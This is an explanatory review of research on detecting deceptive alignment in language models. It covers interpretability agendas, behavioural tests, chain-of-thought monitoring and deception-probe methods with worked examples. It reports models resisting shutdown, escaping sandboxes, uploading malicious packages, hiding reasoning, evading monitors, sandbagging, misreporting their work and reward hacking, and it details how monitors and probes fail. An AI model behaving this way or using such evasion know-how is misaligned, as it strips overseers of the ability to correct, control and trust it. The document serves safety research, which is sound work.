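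DeepMind's team sometimes found that it could explain a model's behavior without examining its internals. The team gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a series of math problems and told it that requesting the next one would lead to a shutdown, which it could prevent by disabling a script. The model sometimes disabled the script, even when the instructions asked it to allow the shutdown. Its chain of thought suggested that it was confused because it couldn't both finish the problems and shut down. When the researchers wrote that shutdown took absolute precedence, the model always complied. This was a good test of whether alarming behavior had an innocent explanation, but unlike a deceptively aligned model, Gemini wasn't concealing its reasons.

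The team recognizes that its measurable tasks can mislead too. A lie detector that catches only explicit admissions such as "I should lie now" could do very well on a benchmark and still miss strategic deception. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* (2026) objects that if interpretability research has to beat behavioral methods that need fewer resources on every task, only work that improves the score will survive, even if other work taught researchers more about the model.

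On December 3, 2026, a year after DeepMind's announcement, Anthropic described a similar change. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that the team had mainly pursued a long-term program to understand networks fully by breaking them into interpretable components. Over the past year, it had moved toward work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, along with new research that describes what models do at different levels of abstraction.

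Anthropic's reasons were more favorable to interpretability than DeepMind's. Lindsey writes that safety teams increasingly need interpretability to understand misaligned behavior, catch it in training and deployment, and anticipate how training will affect future models. Claude and other AI systems had attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators often needed to know what a model was "thinking" when it acted. He also expects outputs and written reasoning to become less informative as models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Anthropic thus moved away from full understanding partly because it needed internal evidence sooner. This change supports Nanda's doubts about that goal, but it also gives interpretability a larger role in current safety work than he expected in May 2025, when he considered chain-of-thought monitoring an easier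 place to start.

### The defense of full reverse-engineering

Gao wrote his essay partly in response to such changes in research program. He compares behavioral experiments to fixing software by having it print a few values at a time. Each experiment gives only a little information, and together they can suggest a misleading picture. A debugger, which lets a programmer inspect the program as it runs, may reveal several wrong assumptions at once. Gao thinks a mechanistic understanding of networks would help in the same way when two explanations predict the same behavior, which is the difficulty when a model may be scheming.

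He also expects future AI to look very different from current models. Developers who know why a method works have a better chance of noticing when it is about to fail. He writes that some pragmatic methods will definitely break, and that their users are only hoping the methods last long enough. A commenter on his essay added that developers who rely on an internal signal without understanding it will encourage models to evade it. A deeper understanding might let developers fix the cause of a problem instead.

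Gao points to progress on simpler circuits. In 2022, researchers explained one simple behavior with more than two dozen attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between tokens. Each head had 64 channels, for a total of more than 1,500. Gao and his colleagues can now explain behaviors of roughly similar complexity with about six channels and neurons. But they do this in small models that they train from scratch to be easier to interpret, so the comparison with existing models isn't direct. Gao hopes the field can first produce a fully interpretable GPT-1, the small language model OpenAI released in 2018, and use what it learns to move on to larger models.

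One critic in the comments doubted that full understanding was possible even in principle, because a person can't hold all the detail of a large model in mind. Looking up the relevant parts for each question doesn't solve this, since a fully reliable answer must rule out hidden structure elsewhere that would change it. Networks also contain parts that compensate when researchers disable others, which makes even approximate arguments difficult. The critic also asked why the work should be called ambitious if it aims only to give somewhat better answers than other methods. Gao concedes that full understanding might not be possible, but thinks the potential benefit justifies the attempt.

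In October 2026, Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the startup Goodfire, gave supporters of the ambitious program new reason for hope by arguing that most neurons are much easier to interpret than researchers had believed. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that in 2023 he could interpret only 1.7 percent of the neurons in GPT-2 XL, an early language model. Using modern AI tools, he now estimates that about 70 percent of a random sample of 500 have one main meaning. *I Can See Everything*, by thezvi, quotes him putting the figure at roughly 90 percent for a newer model, Qwen3-32B, with only 2 to 4 percent not yet understood. He suggests that understanding a whole network may be easier than finding "deception" in it directly, because each explained neuron limits the possible explanations of the others.

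If these preliminary estimates hold up, they weaken Nanda's point about superposition. But as thezvi notes, the 1.7 and 90 percent figures aren't directly comparable. Knowing each neuron's main meaning also falls short of understanding the neuron well enough to replace it with its explanation. Nanda's response, as Hindustan Times reports it, concerns how neurons work together. A neuron that detects pointed objects could contribute to a plan to take over the world when it fires with one that represents socks, and reading the two labels separately would not reveal the plan.

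## The case that the evidence has to be behavioral

Nanda's doubts are mostly about how often interpretability would catch a deceptive model. But even a correct detection helps only if people act on it. In *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral*, a Redwood Research author argues that evidence from a model's internals alone probably wouldn't convince the people who would have to respond.

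Executives and government officials acting on evidence of deceptive alignment would face an expensive decision, such as withdrawing a model or spending much more on safety. An executive would have to give up revenue while competitors carried on, and a government might have to overrule companies that said their models were fine. Few of these people could judge whether a probe works. A log of a model sabotaging a research project is easier to understand, even for a rival company that has never used the developer's tools.

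Suppose researchers train an extra output on a network to report honestly what the network expects to happen. The model proposes an action, and the extra output reports that the action would have very bad consequences, in a way that is unlikely to be an accident. But nobody can see how the harm would come about, even after an explanation. The author thinks the method is unlikely to have excellent theoretical and experimental support, and doubts that the warning would bring a strong response even if it did. The author has the same doubt about a deception probe that fires more when researchers give a model a fake opportunity to escape.

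The author therefore thinks that convincing evidence has to rest at least partly on behavior that many people can understand. Internal evidence could be enough if it were closely connected to behavior. For example, if researchers could read malign reasoning from a model's activations and use it to predict what the model did next, skeptics could check the predictions.

One reader suggested that interpretability researchers take the essay as a challenge to communicate better. Clearer explanations would probably help, but a record of verified results might help more. Courts accept DNA matches that jurors can't check because laboratories have tested the method on many samples of known origin. Deception probes have no such record, since researchers have few examples of strategic deception they can confidently label.

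Behavioral evidence may also become unavailable. Debate, in which AI systems argue about an action before a human judge, can help people understand harms they would otherwise miss. But if a model's actions became too complex for even a good debate to explain, the model could do harm without leaving evidence that would persuade anyone. The case for behavioral evidence is about what would move people to act, and it doesn't guarantee that they will have such evidence when they need it.

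### What internal evidence could still do

The Redwood essay still gives interpretability several uses. For example, researchers could use it to find an input on which a model does something terrible, then show people the behavior. They would have to avoid searching too aggressively, because with enough effort they might make any model look misaligned.

Interpretability could also help people work out why a model did something bad. In an assessment of its models' cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic describes how Claude Mythos 5 worked hard to get a malicious package onto PyPI, the public site where Python programmers get most of the software they install. The model repeatedly wrote in its chain of thought that it believed it was in a simulation, despite clear evidence that it was on the real internet. Its behavior alone shows that the upload was harmful. But a model that sincerely misread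 the evidence needs a different correction from one that wrote down an excuse, and its activations might help tell the two apart. The Redwood author would let such evidence support one interpretation of an incident, but wouldn't rely heavily on it.

Detection can be useful even if it convinces only a few people. If employees believed a warning, they could restrict what the model was allowed to do, and researchers could test whether a new training method removed the problem.

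### Segerie's case for other methods

An older critique, Charbel-Raphaël Segerie's *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (2023), goes further and doubts that interpretability is the best way to find deception. Segerie claims that other methods would probably work better for almost anything people want to use interpretability for, especially countering deceptive alignment. He says he deliberately erred on the side of making his claims too strong so that readers would dispute them. He writes that if DeepMind announced it had discovered deception in a GPT model, it would most likely have done so by ordinary prompting.

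Segerie mainly objects to the idea that researchers could list all of a model's features and look for dangerous ones. A feature that responds to guns might belong to a dangerous model or just to one that can recognize guns. A model's awareness of its situation probably depends on ordinary information such as the date and what its users need, and removing that information would make the model less useful. He also points out that only the top two of the eight levels of transparency in Hubinger's 2022 essay offer some means of combating deception. In 2023, Segerie thought the field had reached level two.

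Some of this is out of date. Segerie wrote that, to the best of his knowledge, interpretability had taught researchers nothing about deception. Anthropic's later experiment on evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5 is a reasonable counterexample, but it also fits his prediction that interpretability alone was unlikely to lead to such a discovery.

In place of interpretability, Segerie recommended checking models for inconsistencies, having AI systems check one another, and studying small models of deceptive alignment. He also suggested monitoring for the prerequisites for deception, such as long-term goals and situational awareness. Above all, he wanted to prevent deception by keeping models' reasoning readable. He didn't think a network could plan a takeover in a single forward pass (one run through its layers), so he expected that the first human-level systems would have to write some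 of the plan down. He put the chance of models having such "translucent thoughts" at about 60 percent, while Fabien Roger, who proposed the hypothesis, put it at 20 percent.

### How to make behavioral tests harder to pass

Behavioral testing can involve more than asking a model whether it is aligned. For example, testers can question several copies of a model that can't communicate with each other. If the copies changed a program for an honest reason, their explanations should be compatible. If each copy chose at random from ten equally plausible excuses, two copies would agree 10 percent of the time. But the copies have the same weights and might all choose the same excuse, so testers have to ask about details that an improvised story would leave open.

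Researchers can also vary how realistic a test looks. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) uses the term "evaluation invariance" for how consistently a model behaves whether or not it believes it is in a test. If a model broke the rules in 1 percent of obvious tests and 5 percent of convincing ones, its developers would know not to trust the lower figure. Equal rates would be more reassuring, but only if the model had found one version more convincing. A model that misbehaves only when it sees the factors of RSA-2048 would still pass both versions.

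Real incidents are a good source of realistic tests. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. OpenAI later built a test from the incident to see whether a model would stay within its limits when its task was difficult or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol exceeded those limits in 48 percent of cases without safeguards, while its successor, GPT-6 Astra, never did.

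Anthropic gave its models more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an environment meant to isolate a program from other systems. Most of the tasks could be solved only by escaping. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Mythos 5 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 39 percent of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21 percent, and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1 percent. Executives and governments could easily understand these results. However, Mythos 5.2 and its more restricted version, Fable 5.2, said more often than any other recent Claude model that they suspected a test. Anthropic acknowledges that this makes their behavior outside tests harder to predict, and cheema complains that the company gives little or no estimate of how this suspicion changes Mythos 5.2's behavior.

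Developers can also train for candor by rewarding a model for admitting mistakes and shortcuts, then checking its reports on tasks where they know what happened. Models can differ greatly in this kind of honesty. The agency Digital Applied (2026), summarizing an Anthropic system card (a document that describes a model's tests and risks), gives a rate of dishonest code summaries of 4.6 percent for Claude Fable 5 and 65.2 percent for the earlier Sonnet 4.6. But developers can directly reward only the confessions they know how to verify, so a deceptively aligned model could report every shortcut in its code and still say nothing about its aims.

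Chain-of-thought monitoring gives developers a chance to notice a plan before the model carries it out. In the same summary, Digital Applied reports a test in which a monitor that read the chain of thought missed no sabotage. When the model stopped narrating what it was doing, the monitor missed 9.2 percent, so its perfect record depended on the model writing down its reasoning.

### Can models control what they write in their reasoning?

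In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* provided encouraging evidence that models could not easily disguise their reasoning. The study tested 13 models on more than 13,000 tasks. Each task paired a problem from an existing benchmark with an instruction about the reasoning, such as to use only lowercase letters or avoid a relevant keyword. "Controllability" was the share of reasoning traces that followed the instruction.

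Scores ranged from 0.1 percent to 15.4 percent. Business Standard identifies the lowest scorer as DeepSeek R1, whose weights are public. The conference abstract *Reasoning Models Struggle to Control their Chains of Thought* gives an example in which researchers told models to reason about a genetics problem without using the word "chromosome". Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed instructions like this only 5 percent of the time. Models often noticed in their reasoning that they were breaking the rule and then kept breaking it, so they evidently understood the rule.

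Larger models had somewhat more control, but control fell when models reasoned for longer. In one small model, OLMo-3-7B, it also fell by more than a factor of ten during reinforcement learning on mathematics. Telling models that someone was monitoring them raised their scores only slightly. Chen, McCarthy and colleagues, who ran the study, noticed that newer Claude models scored lower than older ones. One of their guesses was that the newer models had undergone more reinforcement learning.

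The result was good news, but the test didn't directly measure deceptive alignment. Following an instruction about lowercase letters is different from hiding an intention, and OpenAI acknowledges that its tasks could overestimate or underestimate a model's ability to evade a monitor. A deceptively aligned model might also fail on purpose, since its developers would trust its reasoning more if they thought the model couldn't control that reasoning. OpenAI called the test a "canary" because it would warn early if models got better at shaping or hiding their reasoning.

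Forkast reports that controllability rose from 16.1 percent in GPT-5.6 Sol to 60.9 percent in GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. If OpenAI measured it the same way as in the March study, Astra's score was about four times the highest score in that study. It now seems much less likely that further training would keep controllability low.

Monitorability also fell. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the company as describing a "substantial decrease" from previous models. OpenAI says in its *Safety overview* (2026) that Astra is less likely than Sol to include incriminating information in its chain of thought. When testers pushed Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform without being detected and could sometimes get past OpenAI's internal monitors on sabotage tasks.

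In most of these tests, OpenAI told Astra to evade its monitors, so the results show its ability to evade them rather than its tendency to do so. On other measures, its behavior improved. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, it received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behavior as Sol. That is probably good news, but if the flags came from a monitor that read the chain of thought, some of the drop could be because Astra's reasoning is less revealing.

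Anthropic's models show signs of a similar problem. Anthropic tested Claude Mythos Preview by having it continue work that already contained small attempts to compromise research. When the model carried on with the attempt, its visible reasoning didn't match its actions 65 percent of the time, compared with 5 percent for Opus 4.6 and 8 percent for Sonnet 4.6, according to the blog monkfrom.earth. The blog also quotes Anthropic's warning that the model could do substantially more reasoning in a single forward pass, which made it more plausible that strategic thinking would never appear in the text.

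Training may have contributed. AISTR's *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card* reports that the code that calculated rewards accidentally had access to the chain of thought in about 8 percent of reinforcement learning cases. Training could then have rewarded the model for how its reasoning looked, although Anthropic said it wasn't sure how large the effect was.

The problem matters for Anthropic's official risk assessment. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) begins its argument about misalignment by claiming that models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", and it lists as a limitation that these capabilities may be stronger than the company believes. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, by thezvi, reports that Anthropic found them stronger in Mythos 5.2 but still too weak to invalidate its argument.

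### If written reasoning becomes less informative

If this trend continues, a harmless-looking chain of thought will become weaker evidence that a model is safe, probably starting with tasks that need little reasoning. OpenAI found no sign that Astra hides messages inside ordinary-looking text, and infers that the risk of evasion may largely be limited to these low-reasoning tasks. A model planning a long cyberattack might still have to write much of the plan down. But a deceptively aligned model that has already learned to wait for an opportunity may need very little reasoning to decide that the opportunity hasn't come.

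Behavioral evidence would still be useful if chain-of-thought monitoring became less accurate. Developers could inspect what a model did, compare copies and build tests from real incidents. Interpretability would not become more accurate as a result of the decline in monitoring. OpenAI says the Astra results underscore the need for auditing techniques that go beyond the chain of thought, but developers would still have to show that any such technique works.

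The concern in the Redwood essay would also become more serious if incriminating reasoning moved from text into activations, because the best evidence against a model might then be the kind that outsiders are least likely to accept. As a partial remedy, the essay suggests that developers commit in advance to a response if a detector gives a certain result. The commitment could even be a legally binding contract, in effect a bet between people who are more worried about misalignment and people who are less worried. Both sides would have to agree beforehand on which detector to trust and what reading would count.

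## How lie and deception detectors work and how well they generalize

The detector in such an agreement would probably be a probe, because probes need little extra compute. They use activations that the monitored model computes anyway, while a monitor that reads transcripts is a second language model that has to process everything the first one writes.

### Building a linear probe

Researchers begin with honest and dishonest text. They run the model on both, record the activations of one layer at each token, and label each set of activations 1 for dishonest or 0 for honest. Then they fit a logistic regression, a formula that turns activations into a probability:

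p = σ(w·h + b)

Here h is the list of activations, w is the probe's direction, and w·h is the sum of activations times multipliers described earlier. The constant b shifts every score by the same amount, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) converts the score z into p, a number between 0 and 1. To fit the probe, an algorithm adjusts w and b until p is high on dishonest examples and low on honest ones. It usually also penalizes large multipliers, so the probe depends less on quirks of a few examples.

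Suppose a layer has only two activations. Two honest tokens give (1, 2) and (1, 3), and two dishonest tokens give (2, 1) and (3, 1). The first activation is higher in the dishonest text and the second is lower, so with a suitable penalty the fit gives w = (1, −1) and b = 0. The honest tokens then score −1 and −2, which σ converts to probabilities of dishonesty of 0.27 and 0.12. The dishonest tokens score 1 and 2, which σ converts to 0.73 and 0.88.

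A new response has three tokens, with activations (3, 1), (2, 2) and (1, 2). Their scores are 2, 0 and −1. The average is 0.33, which corresponds to a probability of 0.58. Averaging is common, but it can dilute a short lie in a long, otherwise honest message. Some probes instead use the highest token score, which is 2 here, but then a single odd token in an honest message can raise a false alarm.

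Researchers set the alarm threshold by running the probe on harmless replies. Many use Alpaca, a public collection of ordinary instructions and answers. If they choose a threshold that flags 1 percent of these replies, and that threshold is 0.9, the response in the example doesn't trigger an alarm, even though the probe scores it as more likely dishonest than honest.

### Looking for knowledge without labels

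A probe like this needs someone to label which examples are dishonest. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) tried to find what a model represents as true without using any labels. They wrote out yes-or-no questions, such as whether cats are mammals, once with the answer "Yes" and once with the answer "No". One version must be true and the other false.

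The model processes both versions. The researchers subtract the average activations of all the "Yes" versions from each "Yes" version, and do the same for "No", so that the probe can't just detect the last word. They then fit a probe that gives each version a probability of being true, p⁺ for "Yes" and p⁻ for "No", by minimizing

[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to about 1. The second is small when at least one of the probabilities is close to 0, so it penalizes a probe that always outputs 0.5. For example, probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0 + 0.25 = 0.25.

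Averaged over five models and ten datasets, the method answered 71.2 percent of questions correctly, compared with 67.2 percent for the models' own answers and 83.7 percent for a logistic regression trained with labels. In another test, the researchers showed the model UnifiedQA a series of wrong answers, which it tended to imitate. The accuracy of its own answers fell from 80.4 to 70.9 percent, but the method's accuracy didn't fall. A lie detector needs roughly this kind of signal, one that still tracks what the model knows when the model gives wrong answers.

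However, features other than truth can also satisfy the formula if they are opposite for the two answers, such as whether an answer agrees with someone quoted in the text. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) points out that once researchers have removed the difference between "Yes" and "No", the most prominent feature left may not be knowledge. The method also doesn't show which of its two groups is the true one. Burns and colleagues mostly avoided this problem by trying both ways of labeling the groups and reporting the better accuracy.

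### Probes trained on instructions to deceive

Later work mostly returned to using labels and tried to detect the intention to deceive. The best-known example is *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2025). *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) explains how to build this type of probe. Researchers tell the model to pretend to be an honest person or a deceptive one, then feed it the same statement in both cases, such as "The blue whale is the largest mammal on Earth". They leave out the last few tokens so the probe can learn only the effect of the instruction, not whether the statement turned out to be true.

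Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained a probe on data containing only simple facts, yet it scored AUROCs above 0.96 on models that concealed insider trading or deliberately did badly on safety tests. They also reported at least 96 percent recall at a 1 percent false-positive rate. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) of the UK's AI Security Institute rebuilt the probe and could reproduce that recall only by copying an apparent mistake in the released code. The described method set the threshold so that 1 percent of harmless replies had an average score above it, but the code used the 99th percentile of the individual token scores pooled across those replies. When Cooney and colleagues followed the described method, recall fell to 73.2 percent.

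This type of probe also performed poorly on other kinds of deception. When Natarajan and colleagues built one for Gemma 2 9B, a much smaller model, its average AUROC over ten datasets was 0.689. On a dataset where pressure leads the model to contradict facts it has learned, the probe scored 0.374, so it usually ranked honest answers as more deceptive than lies. Other researchers found that such probes often flag fiction and role-play as deceptive.

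Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes with different instructions, facts, layers and tokens to find out which of these most affected performance. The wording of the instructions accounted for 70.6 percent of the variation, and the choice of facts for only 2.5 percent. They then wrote instructions for specific kinds of deception, such as concealment, bluffing and lying under pressure. By picking the best of these for each dataset after seeing the results, they raised the average AUROC to 0.797. The best single probe, selected beforehand using a few held-out examples, reached 0.721. They recommend that organizations decide what kind of deception worries them and choose a probe to match. That is sensible for familiar threats, but developers looking for deceptive alignment don't know what form it will take.

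### Why probes fail on new kinds of text

Probes can fail even when the activations contain the necessary information. When Natarajan and colleagues trained a probe on one part of a dataset and tested it on the rest, it reached an AUROC of at least 0.993 on nine of the ten datasets. But a layer has thousands of activations, and a training set may have only a few hundred examples, so many different directions can separate the honest examples from the dishonest ones. Some of those directions depend on features that accompany deception only in that dataset.

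In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, Kumar (2026) tested probes on Google's Gemma 3 models, which range from 1 billion to 27 billion weights. In the main dataset, the models answered factual questions under instructions either to be honest or to give false answers. Probes separated the two conditions almost perfectly, with AUROCs of at least 0.998. But in 29 to 41 percent of the examples labeled deceptive, the model had given the correct answer anyway. In the 27B model, the probe had an AUROC of 0.998 on these examples and 1.000 on successful lies. So the probe was detecting the instruction to lie, or perhaps an intention to obey it, whether or not the model actually lied.

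Kumar then had the models write honest and deceptive answers in eight styles, including those of a pirate, a robot and a formal academic. Probes trained only on plain answers did much worse on these, and those for the 27B model fell to chance. When Kumar added four of the styles to the training data and tested on the other four, the average AUROC rose to 0.983 for the 27B model and 0.979 for the 4B model. The original probes had failed because their training data were too uniform in style.

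Those tests changed how the models expressed a lie. Kumar also tested probes on different kinds of lie: false answers given on instruction, deception in role-play, and answers that contradict what the model appears to believe. These are the AUROCs for the 27B model:

| Training data | Tested on instructed false answers | Tested on role-play | Tested on contradicted beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructed false answers | 1.00 | 0.46 | 0.15 |
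| Role-play | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.22 |
| Contradicted beliefs | 0.40 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

Each probe is nearly perfect on the kind of lie it was trained on, but only one of the six results on other kinds is clearly better than guessing. A probe with an AUROC of 0.15 would work fairly well if a developer reversed its scores, but the developer would need labeled examples of the new kind of lie to know to do this. Kumar tested whether the probes were reading the wrong layer for the new data, and changing the layer didn't help.

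Researchers might be able to find the parts of a probe's input that generalize to new kinds of deception. Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, trained probes for Llama 3.1 8B on role-play and tested them on other kinds of deception. The ordinary probe scored 0.706 on reports that concealed insider trading and 0.606 on sandbagging, which means deliberately underperforming. They then split the role-play activations into principal components, the directions along which the activations vary most, and searched the first 100 for a small set that would make a probe work on the new data. With 13 or 14 components, a probe that still learned its weights only from role-play scored 0.929 on insider trading and 0.832 on sandbagging.

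That search used labeled examples of the new deception, which someone facing an unfamiliar kind wouldn't have. Yoo and Skapars therefore tried selecting components by their meaning. They gave a language model the role-play examples that scored highest and lowest on each component, then asked it to describe the contrast and rate how well it would apply elsewhere. A probe using the 19 top-rated components scored 0.881 on insider trading but only 0.662 on sandbagging. The insider trading result is encouraging, though the study used only one small model and one training dataset.

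### Training on many kinds of falsehood

In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues at FAR.AI (2026) tried to solve the problem with much more varied data and larger probes. They avoided the question of deceptive intent by looking for knowing falsehoods, which are statements a model makes while believing them to be false. They trained mainly on contextual falsehoods, which can be identified from the transcript alone, such as when a tool reports that a test failed and the model then tells the user it passed. Identifying an introspective falsehood requires separate knowledge of what the model believes. Contextual falsehoods are therefore much easier to collect, and researchers can use the same labeled transcripts with many different models.

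Their dataset, FIBS (Falsehoods in Broad Settings), has 163,016 transcripts from 28 sources. About three quarters come from existing datasets with an added question such as "Did you answer accurately?". The original answer and the reply can each be honest or deceptive, so some models lie and then admit it, and others tell the truth and then deny it. Another 18 percent come from models that are playing deception games, are under pressure to lie, or are continuing a conversation in which the assistant has already behaved disreputably. The researchers balanced honest and deceptive examples, controlled for length, and estimate that 0.74 percent of the labels are wrong. Most of the situations are artificial, though, and only 5.5 percent of the transcripts contain written reasoning.

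They trained four kinds of probe on activations from six layers. The simplest averages the scores of linear probes from different layers, each reading a single token. The second replaces each linear probe with a small neural network. The other two read all the tokens of the last exchange. One, called EFC, combines the layers at each token, compresses the result, and computes a score from the average of the compressed values and how they vary together across tokens. The other, called the "axial" probe, is a small transformer that moves information between tokens and then between layers.

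When monitoring an agent, the researchers ask it a question after each action, such as whether it did anything the user didn't ask for. They supply the answer themselves, once as "Yes" and once as "No", and subtract the probe's score for "Yes" from its score for "No". If the agent has just sabotaged something, the scores might be 0.8 for "No" and 0.3 for "Yes", a difference of 0.5. For an honest agent, they might be 0.4 for "No" and 0.7 for "Yes", a difference of −0.3. The subtraction cancels out anything in the conversation that raises both scores equally.

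The main tests were SHADE-Arena and BashArena, two sets of simulated environments where an agent has an ordinary task and is sometimes also told to carry out a second one secretly. Each probe had to separate the steps after the agent began its secret task from all other steps. Earlier steps in the same runs counted as harmless, so a probe couldn't succeed just by detecting that the agent had a secret instruction. The best probe reached an AUROC of 98.7 percent on SHADE-Arena and 98.0 percent on BashArena, compared with 97.7 and 97.6 percent for the strongest text monitor given only the agent's actions.

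These differences are small, but recall at a 1 percent false-positive rate differed much more. When the agent was Qwen3.5-397B, the EFC probe flagged 25 to 28 percentage points more of the harmful steps than a monitor based on Kimi K3, another large open-weight model. Performance on SHADE-Arena was still improving with the full training set. Probes generally worked better on larger models. The larger probes helped most when applied to Kimi K3, where the EFC and axial probes scored 0.98 and the linear probe scored 0.89.

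The comparison favors the probes in a few ways. The text monitors couldn't see the agent's reasoning, and those based on the newest commercial models did worse than the best open-weight ones because the providers blocked many requests. Hollinsworth and colleagues also set each threshold using the test data, whereas a developer would have to set it before knowing what the harmless steps looked like. On BashArena, they had to ask specifically about a hidden side task because vaguer questions produced too many false alarms. Still, probes trained mostly on short, artificial conversations worked on long agent runs, so they generalized considerably better than earlier probes.

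### How a high AUROC hides missed cases

*AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) shows that an excellent AUROC does little to guarantee high recall. The researchers had nine models carry out everyday tasks in simulated applications under various kinds of pressure, then used a language model to compare each agent's report with what it had done. In one case Gemini 3.1 Pro used up its quota of email queries, deleted nothing, and told the user that it had deleted every eligible thread.

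For false claims like this one, the researchers' linear probe had an AUROC of 0.979. But at a threshold that allowed false alarms on 1 percent of harmless turns, it caught only 18.9 percent of the deceptive runs. It caught 56.8 percent when 2 percent false alarms were allowed, and all of them at 5 percent. As in the earlier example with 1,000 honest transcripts, a few high-scoring harmless cases barely lowered the AUROC but pushed the 1 percent threshold above the scores of most deceptive runs.

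The test had only 37 runs with false claims, so 18.9 percent is 7 runs, and the figure could easily change with more data. The false-positive rate is also per turn, so an honest run of 16 turns, about the average length, would raise at least one false alarm roughly 15 percent of the time if the errors were independent. Zhang and colleagues trained the probe on the activations of an open-weight model, GLM-4.7-Flash, as it read Gemini's transcripts, rather than on Gemini's own activations. The result is therefore some evidence of how well false reports can be detected from the activations of a model reading them, but not of what Gemini knew when it wrote them.

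A probe's threshold can also fail on new data even when the probe still ranks lies above honest answers. Liars' Bench, a collection of 72,863 lies and honest answers from four open-weight models, includes cases where models claim not to know the answers to hazardous questions that they can answer. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) found that a standard probe on the middle layer of Llama 3.3 70B was good at ranking these lies above honest answers to the same sort of question. But the probe flagged none of the lies when its threshold was set to flag only the top 1 percent of ordinary Alpaca replies.

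Even the good ranking may have little to do with lying. Of the 139 lies Llama told in this test, 125 were denials of knowledge, so checking whether a reply denies knowing the answer gives an AUROC of 0.916. Al Zami and colleagues therefore compared 78 lies with 112 honest denials that all used the same sentence, "I do not know the answer." In this comparison, directions based on honest and deceptive role-play did no better on Llama than random directions.

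They had more success with a direction based on what the model knows. They found it by comparing questions the model could answer with questions nobody could, each followed by the same denial. The direction distinguished lies from identical honest denials on two of the four models, and narrowly on a third. But even with thresholds set separately on each dataset's honest answers, none of the six detectors they tested this way caught more than 47 percent of the lies at a 1 percent false-positive rate.

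### Why researchers mostly study requested lies

In most of these tests, researchers told the model to lie, mainly for practical reasons. Models rarely deceive spontaneously, so researchers would have to search many transcripts to find enough examples and then show that each one was a lie and not an error. Telling the model to lie produces as many examples as they need, with labels that are usually right.

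Cooney and colleagues point out that to prove a model lied, researchers have to show that it believed something else, which already requires a kind of lie detection. Test sets may therefore contain mostly lies that are easy to recognize in some other way. Even instructions don't completely solve the problem of labeling lies, because a model told to play a character might temporarily adopt the character's beliefs.

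They compared two kinds of lying to see how much instructions matter. For the first, they wrote 64 prompts that gave models various reasons to lie about facts they knew. Across 31 open-weight models, every detector they tried tended to work better on more capable models. For the second, they trained 13 model organisms to have a secret, such as deliberately failing math questions in English, and to deny it when asked. They kept only cases where the model's written reasoning showed that it knew the secret.

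The probe of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues did much worse on the trained models. Its median balanced accuracy fell from 0.85 to 0.52. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed, so a detector that never raises an alarm scores 0.5. The probe's AUROC fell less, from 0.91 to 0.75, so part of the problem was again the threshold.

The same probe also did poorly when researchers prompted a model, rather than training it, to keep one of the secrets (that it knew the user's gender), so training wasn't the only cause. A different probe, which read the model's activations as it answered the question "did you lie?", worked well on the prompted version but less well on the trained one. This suggests that training a model to lie can change its activations in ways that tests with prompted lies won't reveal. The FIBS probes later did well on several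 of these model organisms, so the difficulty may not be permanent.

Researchers can also study misbehavior that nobody requested. *AgentDecept* studies misleading reports, and Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) studies reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score by a shortcut instead of doing the task properly. Goodfire sells interpretability tools, so it has a commercial interest in showing that probes work. It reports reward hacking in 50 to 96 percent of runs by three leading open-weight models on three common benchmarks. Its definition seems broad, since its examples include reasoning about hidden tests and copying a solution from memory.

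Goodfire looked for a signal of cheating by taking two groups of simple synthetic code examples and subtracting the average activations of one group from those of the other. In the earlier example with two activations, this method would subtract the honest average (1, 2.5) from the dishonest average (2.5, 1) to get (1.5, −1.5), which points the same way as the logistic regression's (1, −1). Goodfire then looked for internet text that strongly activated the direction. One passage was about manufacturers designing computers to be fast only during speed tests, and another was about an AI system that cheated by hiding information in an image. Neither passage resembles the original code, which is some evidence that the direction represents a general idea of gaming a measure.

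Goodfire says its probes generalize well beyond their training data and catch cases that chain-of-thought monitors miss. If other researchers confirm this, probes can detect at least one kind of misbehavior that models engage in without being told to. But unlike a model that is cheating on a test, a deceptively aligned model that is waiting for an opportunity might not be doing anything wrong yet.

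## Whether deceptive alignment leaves its own mark inside a network

To detect a deceptively aligned model before it acts, developers would need to know what to look for inside it. A detector could look for a false statement, an intention to mislead, an aim that persists across situations, or a belief that someone is watching. One lie can involve all four, but they can also occur separately.

| Case | False statement | Intention to mislead | Unintended aim | Belief that it is being tested |
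|---|---|---|---|---|
| A model follows an instruction to play a swindler | Yes | Unclear | No | Possibly |
| An aligned model remarks that a scenario looks artificial | No | No | No | Yes |
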